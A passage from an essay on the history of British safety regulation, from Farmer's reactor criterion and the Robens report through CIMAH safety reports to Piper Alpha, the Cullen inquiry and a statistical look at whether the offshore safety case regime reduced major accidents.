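The last column shows the average amount released per year by accidents of each size at the permitted frequency. With a slope of −1, this average would be the same for every size, and one large accident would count the same as ten accidents a tenth as large. Because the slope is steeper than that, one large accident counts as worse than the ten smaller ones.

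The criterion has a weakness, because the line limits each accident separately. A reactor with hundreds of possible accidents just below the line could be more dangerous than one with a few. An assessor must therefore also add up the risks, and the total depends on estimating the frequency of events that may never have happened.

Farmer's line is an early example of a safety goal that lets the designer choose how to meet it. It came from the UK Atomic Energy Authority, which was exempt from licensing, and was a proposal for judging reactors rather than a rule in the 1965 Act.

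The American Nuclear Society's *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* (2025) says that the fire inspired later risk studies, including the American reactor safety study known as WASH-1400. That study found that seemingly minor events, such as small coolant leaks and human error, contributed more to the risk than the single catastrophic failures that designers had planned for. The society suggests that human error and excess heat in the graphite at Windscale fit the same pattern. The comparison is plausible, but it applies a later method to the fire, so it is weak evidence that the fire led to the method.

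### Goals with detailed expectations

The inspectorate later published Safety Assessment Principles, which set out what inspectors look for in a safety case. Brookes-Mann dates them to 1979. Nuclear Engineering International links them to a review of whether an American-designed pressurised water reactor could meet British requirements, and places this among developments in the 1980s.

The public inquiry into that reactor, planned for Sizewell in Suffolk, also influenced the principles by adding pressure for clearer safety goals. The inquiry inspector decided to examine how the nuclear inspectorate worked. The chief nuclear inspector, Laurence Williams, later said that having to explain the inspectorate's decisions had considerably advanced both the principles and its thinking on how much risk was tolerable.

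A licensee must identify hazards systematically and explain why its risks meet the ALARP test, but the principles do not prescribe procedures and ONR does not prescribe the format of a safety case. ONR also expects a licensee to provide several layers of protection and to follow good engineering practice or justify departing from it.

Brookes-Mann finds the principles in some ways more prescriptive about engineering than about risk assessment. For serious faults, they set clear expectations for reliability, spare equipment and using different kinds of equipment to do the same job. Using different kinds helps because identical devices can all fail for the same reason.

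ONR applied these expectations when it reviewed the EPR, a reactor designed for use in several countries. The designers calculated that the risk of failure in the control and instrumentation systems met the numerical criteria. As Brookes-Mann describes it, this did not make the engineering acceptable to ONR, which objected because the systems were too complex and not varied enough.

Licensees can also come to treat detailed guidance like a set of rules. Brookes-Mann reports that some newer licensees rely on ONR's technical guides for inspectors, although ONR says the guides are not meant for this purpose. He compares this to preparing for an exam with the mark scheme. Established licensees depend more on internal practices they have refined by submitting safety cases and revising them after ONR's review.

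## Chemical plants from the Robens report to the 1984 safety reports

By the time of the Piper Alpha disaster in 1988, British law already set broad safety goals for almost every onshore workplace and required the most hazardous chemical plants to justify their safety in written reports. The goals came from a general review of workplace safety law led by Lord Robens, and the reports came from concern about explosions and toxic releases.

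### The Robens report's case against detailed rules

Robens was chairman of the National Coal Board, the state mining company. He and six colleagues spent two years on *Safety and Health at Work* (1972), usually called the Robens report. They thought the most basic fault of the existing system was that "there is too much law". Nine groups of statutes had nearly 500 sets of regulations under them, including rules from 1903 on cutting files by hand. A new factory regulation took five years on average to get from first draft to final form.

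The committee also doubted that more rules would prevent most accidents. In 1966 factory inspectors had watched 140 construction sites for six months. Only 50 of the 270 reportable accidents clearly involved a breach of regulations, and the inspectors blamed most of the accidents on working habits, untidy sites and human error. The committee called apathy the most important single reason for accidents at work. It argued that a mass of detailed rules made apathy worse, because employers and workers came to see safety as the state's job.

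The Robens report recommended that regulations state objectives wherever practicable and leave the methods to codes of practice, which are easier to revise. The committee pointed out that some laws already worked this way. The Alkali Act of 1906 required factories to use the "best practicable means" of preventing offensive fumes, and the chief inspector published standards for meeting that duty.

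The Robens committee did not reject prescriptive rules altogether. Reported power press accidents fell from 503 in 1964, the year before detailed regulations for the machines were made, to 159 in 1971. The committee accepted that nobody could prove the regulations caused the drop, but considered the figures strong evidence that such rules can work.

### Too little law for the largest hazards

The committee made almost the opposite complaint about major accidents. A factory could usually introduce a dangerous new process without telling the Factory Inspectorate. The special controls on explosives and petrol did not cover several widely used substances that were at least as dangerous, such as liquefied petroleum gas and phosgene. Officials had been discussing the gap since 1968 without reaching firm conclusions. In September 1970 a fire at a gas depot in London threw burning containers into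 nearby houses.

The committee recommended licensing for sites such as bulk stores of dangerous chemicals, which it described as a tight means of control. It also wanted a special unit of inspectors for large-scale hazards. It opposed licensing ordinary workplaces, partly because employers might come to think the licensing authority was responsible for controlling the risks.

The Robens committee wanted fewer detailed rules for ordinary workplaces but stronger state control of the most dangerous ones. The claim that regulation moved from prescribing precautions to setting goals is therefore more accurate for everyday injuries than for major accidents.

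### How the committee reached its view

As Wilkinson points out, the Robens review was planned and was not a response to a disaster. In *Accidents and Apathy*, the historian Christopher Sirrs uses government and trade union archives to explain why it took place. In 1967 the Ministry of Labour proposed revising the main factory and office laws, but unions and employers could not agree on the proposal. Barbara Castle, the minister who inherited the problem, appointed the Robens committee in May 1970 largely to break the deadlock.

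Disasters still influenced the committee's thinking. Robens was running the Coal Board in 1966 when a heap of colliery waste slid onto the Welsh village of Aberfan and killed 144 people. His committee regretted that so much safety law had followed unforeseen disasters, and wanted a more forward-looking system.

Sirrs traces the "Robens philosophy" to beliefs that officials already held. Factory inspectors had preferred persuasion to prosecution since the nineteenth century. Their chief, John Plumbe, told the Robens committee that more prosecutions could be counterproductive, and Sirrs finds that the committee accepted this uncritically. Civil servants on loan from the Department of Employment prepared the committee's briefing papers. Robens had also argued in a 1970 book, before the committee met, that regulation encouraged industry to leave safety to the government.

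The Trades Union Congress disagreed and wanted more inspectors, higher fines and specific rules, because it thought general duties were harder to enforce. The committee appears to have dismissed this quickly, although recent experience gave the unions' view some support. Government surveys in the 1960s found that employers reported only about 60 per cent of the accidents they legally had to report. The number of workplace safety committees rose from 5,826 in 1966 to 9,847 in 1969, but only after ministers threatened to legislate.

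Critics have attacked the report ever since. In 1973 the writer Patrick Kinnersly said the idea that employers and workers naturally share an interest in preventing accidents was a dangerous myth. The legal scholar Robert Baldwin later called the committee's view of rules and enforcement almost "starry-eyed". Steve Tombs and David Whyte argue that the report became a blueprint for deregulation in the 1980s and 1990s. The historian Arthur McIvor reads the report's emphasis on apathy as a way of blaming workers.

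Sirrs answers that last charge by noting that the committee held managers at least as responsible as workers. The report supports him, as the committee wrote that safety awareness depends on the example set by directors. The broader criticism is harder to dismiss, because the committee did call for "a more effectively self-regulating system", and such a system is weak if the regulator lacks the staff or the will to step in. The argument continues in Brodie (2025), a favourable review in *Work and Health* of a book that describes the years since Robens as "50 years of regulatory failure".

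Most of this dispute concerns ordinary workplaces, but it is also relevant to safety cases, which need a capable regulator as well as a careful operator.

### The 1974 Act and the Flixborough explosion

The *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* put much of the report into law. Employers had to protect their workers, and anyone else their work might endanger, "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Act covered almost everyone at work, including millions whom earlier safety laws had left out. Inspectors could order improvements or stop dangerous work without first going to court. The Act also created the Health and Safety Commission, which made policy and included union and employer representatives, and HSE, which enforced the law.

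On 1 June 1974, while Parliament was still considering the bill, a chemical plant exploded at Flixborough in Lincolnshire. A badly designed modification to the plant had failed, releasing hot, pressurised cyclohexane, a flammable liquid. The vapour formed a cloud, which ignited and exploded. According to *Major Hazards* (Williams, 1992), a history by an HSE official, the blast killed 28 people at the plant and damaged 1,821 houses, shops and factories. Williams counts 36 people injured outside the site, whereas Wilkinson places those 36 on the site and counts another 53 casualties outside it.

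Both men also write that the Commission and HSE already existed when the plant exploded. The dates in *The UK's Health and Safety At Work Act is 50* (Esbester, 2024) show that they did not, because the Act that created them became law only afterwards, on 31 July 1974. This order of events does not mean that Flixborough caused the Act. The Robens report was two years old by then, and a Conservative minister had presented a very similar bill in January 1974.

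Flixborough had a much clearer effect on the control of major hazards. A. C. Barrell's *Developments in the Control of Major Hazards*, written at HSE in December 1984, credits the explosion with creating the political will for control. The chief inspector of factories had already warned about large stores of dangerous chemicals in his report for 1967.

### From a British plan to a European directive

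After Flixborough, the Health and Safety Commission set up an Advisory Committee on Major Hazards, as a minister told MPs in Hansard for 2 May 1975. In its first report, in 1976, this committee of experts proposed a strategy with three parts:

- **Identification.** Operators would tell the authorities if they held more than a set quantity of a listed dangerous substance.
- **Prevention and control.** Operators would assess what could go wrong, how likely it was and what harm it would do, then choose suitable precautions.
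- **Mitigation.** Planners would keep housing away from hazardous sites, and operators and local authorities would prepare for emergencies and warn the public.

Regulations for the first part followed in 1982, and about 1,750 sites had to notify HSE. For the second part, the government planned "hazard survey" regulations, which would have required a site holding at least ten times the notifiable quantity to send HSE a detailed survey of its hazards and precautions. Williams explains that the government changed this plan when the European Commission announced it would propose its own law.

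The European directive of 1982 followed several accidents on the continent. It took its popular name from the best known, which happened in 1976 at Seveso in Italy. A runaway reaction at a pesticide plant there released dioxin, a highly toxic chemical, which contaminated almost 2,000 hectares of land and led to the deaths of more than 70,000 animals.

Williams and Wilkinson both say that British ideas strongly influenced the directive. Officials may overstate their own side's success in a negotiation, but the abandoned hazard survey shows that Britain had been planning a similar document. A British explosion, a British expert committee and an Italian chemical release therefore all contributed to the safety report.

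For the chemical industry, this record partly supports the general history that Buhl and colleagues tell, in which accidents led to safety cases. It gives less support to their explanation that the accidents discredited design rules, because the best-known criticism of detailed rules came before Flixborough and was mainly about everyday injuries.

### What a CIMAH safety report contained

Britain carried out the directive through the Control of Industrial Major Accident Hazards Regulations 1984, known as CIMAH. The written safety report had to describe:

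- the dangerous substances on the site
- the installation itself
- the system for managing it
- the major accidents that could happen
- the measures to prevent and control them and limit their effects.

The report also had to show that the operator had the necessary degree of protection and control. Barrell already called it a "safety case" in 1984, and said operators would have to update it at least every three years. He expected the duty to cover about 250 sites with the largest stocks, and about 1,000 more with smaller amounts of very toxic, flammable or explosive materials. He questioned whether reports from the smaller group were worth the effort.

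Under separate duties, the operator had to write an emergency plan for the site, and the local emergency planning authority had to write one for the surrounding area. The operator also had to tell people nearby what the hazards were and what to do in an accident.

HSE had to evaluate the safety reports, but operators did not need its formal acceptance. Mansfield's 1992 comparison, *Proposed Offshore Safety Cases*, notes that operators only "submitted" them. HSE commented on reports that seemed inadequate, but its silence did not imply approval. It could still use its general power to prohibit dangerous work. This arrangement gave HSE less control than the licensing that Robens had recommended for high-hazard sites, or the formal acceptance that offshore law later required.

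Wilkinson traces CIMAH directly to Robens. That is true of the principle that whoever creates a risk must assess and control it, but the safety report itself owed more to the hazard experts and the directive.

Operators worried about the new duty. Williams recalls discussions with industry about how much detail a report needed and whether it had to quantify risks. Companies also wanted to know whether they would have to fit new safety devices to old plants if the report revealed a problem.

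A new site had to submit its report at least three months before it began operating. Barrell gave the deadline for existing sites as 1 January 1989, about six months after Piper Alpha. The legal duty was older than the disaster, but many chemical plants may not have finished their first safety reports when it happened. CIMAH is therefore good evidence of where the idea came from, though by then it could not have provided much evidence that safety reports prevented accidents.

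### Canvey Island and the calculation of risk

Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, was an early test of how to judge the combined danger from several industrial sites. MPs debated fire safety there in November 1970. The council in neighbouring Thurrock said its district had the largest concentration of oil storage depots in north-west Europe. The Robens committee cited both in a passage on public safety, and warned that danger could build up gradually as different employers added plants to the same area.

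HSE published two studies of the Canvey area, in 1978 and 1981. Barrell calls them "seminal" for evaluating the risk that major hazards pose to the public. Like Farmer's criterion for reactors, the basic method combines the probability of an accident with its likely consequences.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a tank has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of releasing a large cloud of toxic gas. The wind blows towards a certain house one-fifth of the time, and the gas would kill half of the people it reached. For someone who is always at home, the yearly risk of death is:

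1/10,000 × 1/5 × 1/2 = 1/100,000

If ten tanks on different sites each pose this risk to the house, the total is about 1 in 10,000 a year. Each operator might consider its own contribution small. A safety report on one site would not reveal the total, so someone has to study the whole area.

The result is only as reliable as the data used to calculate it. Barrell warned in 1984 that data on equipment failure rates were still "scarce and unreliable", and that data on human error were at best embryonic. Researchers were also very uncertain about how people respond to toxic gas, heat and pressure. Barrell did not believe any single figure could define an acceptable risk, because acceptability is a matter of judgement.

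The Canvey studies also exposed HSE's methods to public scrutiny. Others copied the approach, including at Mossmorran in Scotland, where consultants carried out hazard surveys under HSE oversight as a condition of planning permission.

HSE's advice on building near hazardous sites changed over the same period. At first it recommended a wide safety zone around every site. It then based the zone's size on how far the effects of an accident could reach, and later began to consider how likely the accident was. Barrell attributes these changes to comment, criticism and sometimes outcry from the public. Some people accused HSE of making land near the plants unusable. Barrell still thought nobody would want a school or hospital within range of a fireball from a gas tank, however unlikely it was.

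### The law after CIMAH

A 1987 amendment to the directive revised the threshold quantities for some substances in response to the 1984 gas disaster at Bhopal in India. Another in 1988 extended the rules to many more storage sites after a warehouse fire in Switzerland showed how stored chemicals could cause pollution.

By 1992 the European Commission was proposing a replacement, which Williams describes as both simpler and more demanding. It would cut the list of named substances from 178 to about 37 by using general categories such as "toxic". The law would still be goal-based, but it would specify the contents of safety reports more precisely and require more detail about management. Authorities would have to inspect sites to check that the reports were accurate.

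In Britain, the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations (COMAH) replaced CIMAH in 1999. Wilkinson reported early signs that, while preparing their COMAH reports, some operators had found they could hold smaller stocks of dangerous substances. HSE had not yet examined those reports, which suggests that writing a safety report can be useful in itself. Disasters still happened under both sets of regulations, including explosions at an oil refinery in Milford Haven in 1994 and a fuel depot at Buncefield in 2005.

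## Piper Alpha and what the Cullen inquiry changed

In July 1988 British law required safety reports from large chemical plants but not from North Sea oil platforms. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster led to a similar requirement for platforms. In the standard account, the disaster also showed that prescriptive rules had failed, and goal-setting rules then replaced them. The first claim is partly right. The replacement did happen, but it took ten years and left many prescriptive rules in place.

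### Offshore law before 1988

Britain began licensing North Sea exploration in 1964 with almost no safety law. *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore* (Paterson, 2011) explains that the government wanted the economic benefits of gas quickly, so it applied the onshore licensing rules of the 1930s to the seabed. Companies had to obey any written safety instructions from the minister, who told them to follow the Institute of Petroleum's code of practice. The only penalty for ignoring the code was loss of the licence, which was far too severe for most breaches. The licence also did not bind the contractors who did much of the work.

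In December 1965 the Sea Gem, a BP drilling rig, sank and 13 men died. The members of the inquiry called for a statutory code with credible penalties. But they also thought the industry was so large and complex that generalisations could be "inapt and dangerous", which was a good argument against such a code.

Parliament responded with the Mineral Workings (Offshore Installations) Act 1971. The Act created the post of offshore installation manager, who coordinated safety on board much as a ship's master does, and let ministers add detailed regulations. Officials took until 1980 to produce all eleven sets, ending with the rules on controlling wells. The first set to deal with the substance of health and safety appeared in 1976, the year the Piper field began production.

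This sequence fits the standard account poorly. Offshore regulation started with a loose industry code and became prescriptive because of an earlier disaster. The full set of detailed rules was only eight years old when the Piper Alpha disaster happened.

The law before Piper Alpha was only partly prescriptive. In 1977 the government extended the employer's general duty under the Health and Safety at Work Act to offshore installations, so companies there already had to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". The government also kept the detailed regulations and made the Department of Energy responsible for enforcing both. The department's Petroleum Engineering Division also issued exploration licences. Paterson calls the arrangement untidy at best and incoherent at worst.

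The government had a chance to simplify offshore safety regulation after a blowout in the Norwegian sector in 1977, when it asked a committee under J. H. Burgoyne to review the subject. Frank Dobson, Labour's energy spokesman, later told MPs that the committee had recommended goal-setting and a single safety agency (Hansard (1990)). But the majority wanted the Department of Energy to remain in charge, and ministers agreed. Two members dissented, warning of "shared values and membership of closed groups" among the regulators and the companies. Paterson faults the majority for recognising the problems of running two regimes at once but leaving both in place.

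The 1984 rules on chemical safety reports did not apply offshore either. Wilkinson says the offshore industry had been "insulated" from the development of safety cases. This was in large part because of the decision to leave responsibility for offshore safety with a department that was determined to keep it.

### The night of 6 July 1988

Piper Alpha stood about 110 miles from Aberdeen, at the hub of a network of oil and gas pipelines, and had 226 people on board. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005) summarizes the inquiry's findings about what happened.

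The platform had two pumps for condensate, a mixture of light hydrocarbons such as propane and butane. Normally one ran while the other was on standby. Each had a relief valve to protect it from excess pressure, and the valves were in a different part of the platform from the pumps, according to SPE's *Process Safety*. On 6 July the standby pump was out of service for maintenance. Workers had also removed its relief valve for testing and loosely fitted a metal blank over the open pipe.

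Each job had its own permit to work, a written form meant to stop anyone starting equipment that others were still working on. The valve job was unfinished at the end of the shift, so the supervisor suspended its permit and returned it to the control room, but did not tell the operating staff the state of the work. At the handover, the outgoing shift mentioned the pump but not the valve. The two permits did not refer to each other, and staff had probably filed them in different places.

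Later that evening the running pump failed, and production depended on starting the other one. The control room staff knew only about the permit for the pump repair, so they had the pump put back into service. Condensate leaked past the blank, formed a flammable cloud and exploded.

The explosion ruptured oil lines and disabled emergency systems. The crew had set the diesel fire pumps to manual because divers were in the water, and after the explosion nobody could reach the pumps to start them. Even working pumps might not have helped much, because tests in May had found about half the sprinkler heads blocked in the module where the fires were worst.

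The explosion had cut Piper Alpha's communications, and two connected platforms, Claymore and Tartan, kept pumping for another 30 to 60 minutes. Their managers knew that something was wrong on Piper Alpha but assumed its crew would tell them to shut down if necessary.

After about 20 minutes the fire burned through a gas riser, a pipe connecting the platform to the pipeline from Tartan. The escaping gas became a huge jet of flame, according to *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*. The other oil and gas lines then ruptured one by one. The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha* reports that at its peak the fire released energy about three times as fast as the whole United Kingdom was consuming it.

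Many of the crew had gathered in the accommodation block, as their training told them to, and waited for evacuation. Helicopters could not land, and smoke blocked the way to the lifeboats. Cullen found that the platform's manager took no initiative to save life, and nobody organised an attempt to leave as the block filled with smoke. Smoke inhalation killed 81 people there. Most survivors ignored the plan and climbed down knotted ropes or jumped into the sea. Of the 226 people on board, 61 survived. Two crew members of a rescue craft also died, bringing the death toll to 167.

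### What the inquiry blamed

The inquiry sat for 180 days. According to the Loss Prevention Bulletin, little physical evidence remained and none of the platform's senior managers had survived, so the sequence with the pump is only the most likely explanation.

Cullen strongly criticised the platform's operator, Occidental. Its staff routinely left signatures and gas test results off permits. A worker had died in 1987 partly because of a failure in the same permit system. Occidental pleaded guilty in the resulting case but made no substantive improvement. It was supposed to hold evacuation drills every week but recorded only 13 in one six-month period. About a year before the disaster, an engineering report had warned management that a large gas fire could make safe evacuation very difficult, but managers thought such a fire unlikely.

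These failures are weak evidence against prescriptive rules, because Occidental's staff were disregarding the company's own procedures, and goal-based regulation relies even more heavily on such procedures.

The inspectors should have noticed, but Cullen found their inspections so superficial that they revealed little about the platform's safety. Dobson told the government that the Department of Energy had eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations, and that nine of the 46 posts in its safety section were vacant. John Wakeham, the Energy Secretary, replied that the number of inspectors had doubled to 60 since 1980, which must be based on a different way of counting staff. A shortage of competent inspectors would weaken any kind of regulatory regime.

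But Cullen also objected to the form of the law. In Paterson's summary, Cullen thought prescriptive regulations encouraged companies to concentrate on compliance instead of assessing the risks of their own workplace. He also considered such rules badly suited to accidents in which several parts of a system interact. Piper Alpha was that kind of accident. A leak from one pump became a catastrophe because the fire reached pipelines full of other platforms' gas.

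Occidental had foreseen accidents of this kind, but neither the company nor the law required anyone to assess them systematically. *Formal Safety Assessment of Offshore Structures* (Jongebloed, Wardenier and Vrouwenvelder, 1992) draws this point from the Cullen report. It is the best evidence for the claim about cause, and it matches the reason Buhl and colleagues give for the decline of design rules. But the law lacked a duty to look for major hazards, and Parliament could have added one without repealing any detailed rules. That is roughly what happened in the first few years after the disaster.

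### Where Cullen found the safety case

Cullen explains his reasoning about safety cases in chapter 17 of his report, which Jongebloed and colleagues follow closely. The idea predated his inquiry, and he considered two existing regimes, one for British chemical plants and one for Norwegian platforms, along with what some oil companies were already doing.

Under the chemical regulations of 1984, a team of HSE specialists assessed each safety report and used it to decide what inspectors should look at first. Inspectors normally visited once a year and examined management as well as machinery. Many operators said that writing the report had led them to improve their systems and procedures. The regulations seemed largely to have achieved their aims, but this was an early judgement, and most of the favourable testimony came from people who had written the reports.

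Norway had required a risk evaluation since 1976 for any platform with living quarters alongside drilling or production. Its 1981 guidelines went further:

- Designers had to provide a shelter area.
- They had to consider events such as blowouts, fires, ship collisions and helicopter crashes.
- The results had to meet stated numerical limits.

The Norwegians kept their detailed rules and used risk assessment to correct them. If an assessment showed that a rule was unnecessary, the regulator could grant an exemption, and if it showed that a rule was too weak, the designer had to do more.

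Some companies in the British sector already required safety assessments for major projects before the disaster. BP, for example, reviewed its projects at six stages. The operators' trade association, UKOOA, told the inquiry that the law should require an assessment equivalent to the chemical safety report. The Department of Energy had drafted a similar proposal, but it was weak on management and human error.

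Cullen recommended a duty based broadly on the chemical model. The first of his 106 recommendations, as quoted in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that operators must "submit to the regulatory body a Safety Case" for each installation. The second required the safety case to demonstrate that the company had an adequate system for managing safety, that it had identified and controlled the major hazards, and that people on board had somewhere to shelter and a way to escape.

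Cullen went beyond the chemical regulations in two ways. The regulator would have to accept the safety case, whereas chemical plants only had to submit theirs. Operators would also have to calculate the risk that the shelter and escape routes would fail. Cullen justified the calculation by noting that many people live on platforms as well as work there. Mansfield puts a worker's exposure at about 4,000 hours a year offshore, compared with 2,000 onshore.

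Cullen saw the safety case mainly as a way for a company to assure itself that it was operating safely, and only secondarily as a way to convince the regulator. He therefore wanted the company's own staff to write most of it and consultants to do only specialised work.

### From the report to the law

The government accepted all 106 recommendations on 12 November 1990, the day it published the report. One was to move offshore safety from the Department of Energy to HSE. Cullen had decided "on balance" that HSE should run the new regime. Critics had long said that a department responsible for promoting oil production should not also regulate its safety, but Wakeham told MPs that this was not Cullen's reason. Cullen had found no evidence that the department put production first.

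HSE took over in April 1991. A. C. Barrell, who had written about chemical hazards in 1984, headed its new Offshore Safety Division. In *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (Barrell, 1992), he reports that the division began with about 100 staff, had 226 a year later, including 108 inspectors, and aimed for about 400 by April 1994. The government planned to raise the division's budget from £13 million in 1990/91 to £35 million in 1994/95. Britain was therefore changing its regulator, its spending and its law at the same time, so any later improvement could owe something to each.

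The Offshore Safety Act 1992 gave HSE its own power to enforce offshore law and made it possible to replace the old regulations. HSE consulted on the safety case rules in the same year and received more than 100 responses. Some respondents objected to formal acceptance of safety cases because it went further than the rules for chemical plants. Barrell replied that it would be inconsistent to demand a demonstration of safety and then decline to judge it.

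According to HSE, ministers made the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations in November 1992, and the regulations came into force on 31 May 1993. Companies submitted 215 safety cases for existing installations and designs. All arrived on time except one from Norway, which was a day late, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety*. HSE needed longer to assess them, and Baily (1996), in *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*, dates full implementation to November 1995, more than seven years after the disaster.

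### How goal-based was the change?

Wakeham told MPs in 1990 that the new regulations would set goals "in the main", but that some detailed prescription would still be necessary. The table compares offshore law before and after the reform.

| Subject | July 1988 | By 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| General duty | Protect workers so far as is reasonably practicable | The same |
| Major accidents | No duty to assess them systematically | Safety case must identify the hazards and show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable |
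| Supporting regulations | Eleven detailed sets made between 1972 and 1980 | Mostly goal-setting, with some prescription |
| Regulator | Department of Energy, which also issued licences | HSE |

The second and fourth rows show the clearest breaks with the past. The change in the third row was slow. Barrell noted in 1992 that the main regulations under the 1971 Act were still in force, so the first operators to write safety cases were also following the old rules. Hansard (1996) records four new sets of offshore regulations by March of that year, and Paterson dates the last of the replacements to 1998. He finds that the new regulations set goals on the important matters and keep "some elements of prescription", although their detail makes them look prescriptive at first.

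The reform also brought some quite specific requirements:

- **Emergency shutdown valves.** The government made new regulations on these valves after the Department of Energy's own technical investigation, before Cullen had reported. They can cut off the gas in a pipeline from a burning platform.
- **A temporary refuge.** Every installation needed a place where people could shelter and decide what to do. Cullen wanted the regulator to specify how long it must last and how often it might fail.
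- **Named analyses.** Cullen asked for separate studies of fire, of smoke and gas entering the accommodation, of damage to emergency systems, and of evacuation, escape and rescue.
- **Audits.** Operators had to show that they had adequate arrangements for checking their own safety management.
- **Renewal.** They had to resubmit the safety case every three years and have it accepted again.

The old regulator required the shutdown valves through an ordinary prescriptive rule, in direct response to the way Piper Alpha burned. Operators could choose the design of the refuge, but the regulator set minimum standards for it. During the consultation, some companies complained that the guidance on refuges was too prescriptive and was based too heavily on large platforms. HSE agreed to be flexible about small and unmanned installations, but refused to drop minimum standards altogether.

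Experts still disagree about whether to classify the regime as prescriptive. Nancy Leveson, the critic whose work Buhl and colleagues cite, has pointed out that an order to produce a safety case is itself prescriptive. Wilkinson replies in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that this is true only "in a narrow, academic sense", because the operator decides what to argue in the safety case. But he also argued in a 2002 paper that effective regimes need goal-setting, prescription, self-regulation and a strong regulator together.

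The simpler story had appeared by September 1991, more than a year before the safety case regulations existed. Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* described a move from "rigid regulations applied to all installations equally" to a system in which operators identify their own hazards. It fairly summarized what Cullen had recommended, though not yet the law, and it left out the general duty that had applied offshore since 1977.

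### The labour account

Some historians and sociologists regard the reform as a settlement that suited the oil companies. Their argument starts well before Piper Alpha. In *The Other Price of Britain's Oil* (1982), the criminologist W. G. Carson blamed the industry's poor safety record largely on the hurry to get the oil ashore. He thought successive governments had shared this hurry and let it weaken both the law and its enforcement. The disaster six years later made his warnings look well founded, and Paterson relies on Carson for much of his account of the early regime.

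After the disaster, offshore workers formed the Offshore Industry Liaison Committee, an unofficial body that organised across unions. It led strikes in 1989 and 1990 over safety and union recognition. In the Commons, Dobson called on the government to help reverse "all the sackings and blacklistings". The workers asked for power over safety decisions, whereas Cullen's main proposals concerned companies' duties to the regulator.

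Charles Woolfson, John Foster and Matthias Beck developed this criticism in *Paying for the Piper* (1996). Woolfson summarised it in a newspaper article, *Safety on North Sea oil platforms is being hampered by free market philosophy*. He says the industry "effectively vetoed" successive sets of regulations in negotiations with HSE. By his account, companies dismissed any specific target as old-fashioned and prescriptive, and used the language of modern goal-setting to keep their discretion. He cites a confidential note of a meeting at which Tim Eggar, the energy minister, urged the operators to leave "no stone unturned" in finding rules to remove.

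There is good evidence that the companies liked the reform. UKOOA's director general said he was pleased with the single regulator and the formal safety assessments, both of which his organisation had proposed to the inquiry (Oil & Gas Journal's *Industry Embraces Cullen Report Recommendations*). Cullen also endorsed the view of the head of Conoco's British business that safety could not be legislated. Unions did not get what they wanted on representation. When the Labour MP Stanley Orme asked whether onshore safety regulations would now apply in full on platforms, Wakeham said no. Wakeham said Cullen had rejected the "simplistic equation of union recognition and safety".

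Defenders of the reform can reasonably reply that the unions and the Labour Party had wanted HSE to take over, and that the companies lost on other points. HSE insisted on formal acceptance and on minimum standards for refuges despite the companies' objections. Offshore workers had gained the right to elect safety committees, and a second Act in 1992 protected safety representatives from dismissal or other penalties for doing their job. UKOOA expected its members to have spent £750 million on safety by the end of 1990, although Woolfson is sceptical of the industry's spending claims.

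Operators can support a law both because it works and because it leaves them in control, so the industry's approval does not settle the matter. Woolfson's charge that the companies had a veto fits the safety case regulations less well than the supporting regulations that followed, where the companies had more room to argue that a specific requirement was inconsistent with the new approach. The labour account also gives a different explanation for why goals replaced rules. Cullen's reasons concerned how accidents happen, but the change lasted partly because the people it regulated preferred it.

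## Whether the offshore regime reduced major accidents

Britain has had no offshore accident on the scale of Piper Alpha since its safety case regime took full effect in November 1995. *Lessons from the North Sea* (Steinzor 2011), an American legal critique, reports that supporters cite this as evidence that the regime works. But accidents that kill 100 people are so rare that 31 years without one proves very little. Smaller accidents are common enough to count, but the main British data series on them has no figures from before Piper Alpha. The best evidence that the regime improved safety comes from changes that operators made to their platforms while preparing safety cases.

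### What 31 years without a disaster can prove

British offshore production ran for about 21 years, from 1967 to 1988, before an accident killed more than 100 people. No accident on that scale has happened in the roughly 31 years since November 1995. Even if the regime made no difference and the underlying rate of such accidents never changed, the second period could be longer than the first by luck, and we can calculate how likely that is.

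Let λ be the average number of these accidents per year. If they happen at random, the chance of getting through t years without one is e^(−λt). The chance that the second wait is at least r times as long as the first is then:

P = ∫ λe^(−λt) × e^(−λrt) dt = 1/(1 + r)

The integral runs over every possible length t of the first wait, and λ cancels out, so the result doesn't depend on the true accident rate. Here r is 31/21, which gives 1/(1 + 31/21) = 21/52, or about 40%. This is also the chance that a single disaster, striking at a random moment in 52 years, would fall in the first 21.

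If a regime changed the rate to c times the old one, the same method gives 1/(1 + cr).

| True change in the accident rate | Chance of a second wait this long |
|---|---|
| Doubled | 25% |
| No change | 40% |
| Fell by 70% | 69% |
| Fell by 90% | 87% |

The record is less than twice as likely if the regime cut the risk by 70% as if it changed nothing, so it is only slight evidence that the regime worked. The record would not be very surprising even if the regime had doubled the risk. Britain would have to go about 400 years without such an accident before the chance of that happening with no change in risk fell to 5%, a common threshold in statistics.

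The calculation assumes that accidents are independent and that their rate was constant within each period. It also depends on the choice of dates. Starting the second wait in July 1988, immediately after the disaster, makes it 38 years and lowers the figure to 36%. The threshold of 100 deaths is also a choice, made with the knowledge that the disaster killed 167 people.

The weakest assumption is that every year carried the same risk, since there were few platforms in the early years. An MP gave the number of installations as 217 in 1990, and HSE had accepted 225 safety cases by the end of November 1995. About 332 installations were operating in 2014/15, according to Oil & Gas Advancement, a trade publication. If the number grew steadily from zero in 1967 to 217 in 1988, the first period contained roughly 2,300 installation-years. If it has averaged 280 since 1995, the second period contains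 about 8,700. The ratio r then rises from 1.5 to 3.8, and the chance of waiting this long if the rate had not changed falls to about 21%.

That is better evidence for the regime, but still weak. It may also overstate the case for the regime, because some of the installations counted are small or have nobody on board and could never have an accident with 100 deaths. A better count would include only large, crewed platforms.

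### The claim of a 90% fall in deaths

An AI wiki claims more precisely that the offshore fatality rate fell by 90% between 1988 and 2018. This figure does not match HSE's counts. HSE recorded no offshore deaths in 2018, so comparing the two years directly gives a fall of 100%. With a workforce of the same size, a rate 90% below that of 1988 would mean about 17 deaths a year, but HSE recorded four in the decade to 2021.

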